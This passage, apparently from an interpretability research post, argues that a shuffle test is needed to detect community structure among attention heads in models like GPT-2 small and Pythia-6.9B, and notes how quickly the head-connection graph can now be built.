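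Wang's comparison with chance can't replace the shuffle test, because it tests each pair of heads separately. If all the heads mainly used the same few directions in the stream, almost every pair would be more aligned than chance predicts, but there would be no communities. A shuffle test would keep the connection strengths and rearrange them among the pairs, much as Filan and colleagues shuffled the edges of their CNN graphs. Shuffling the raw weights wouldn't work as well, since it would reduce nearly all the connections to chance level. Building the graph is no longer the obstacle, since Wang's program takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.
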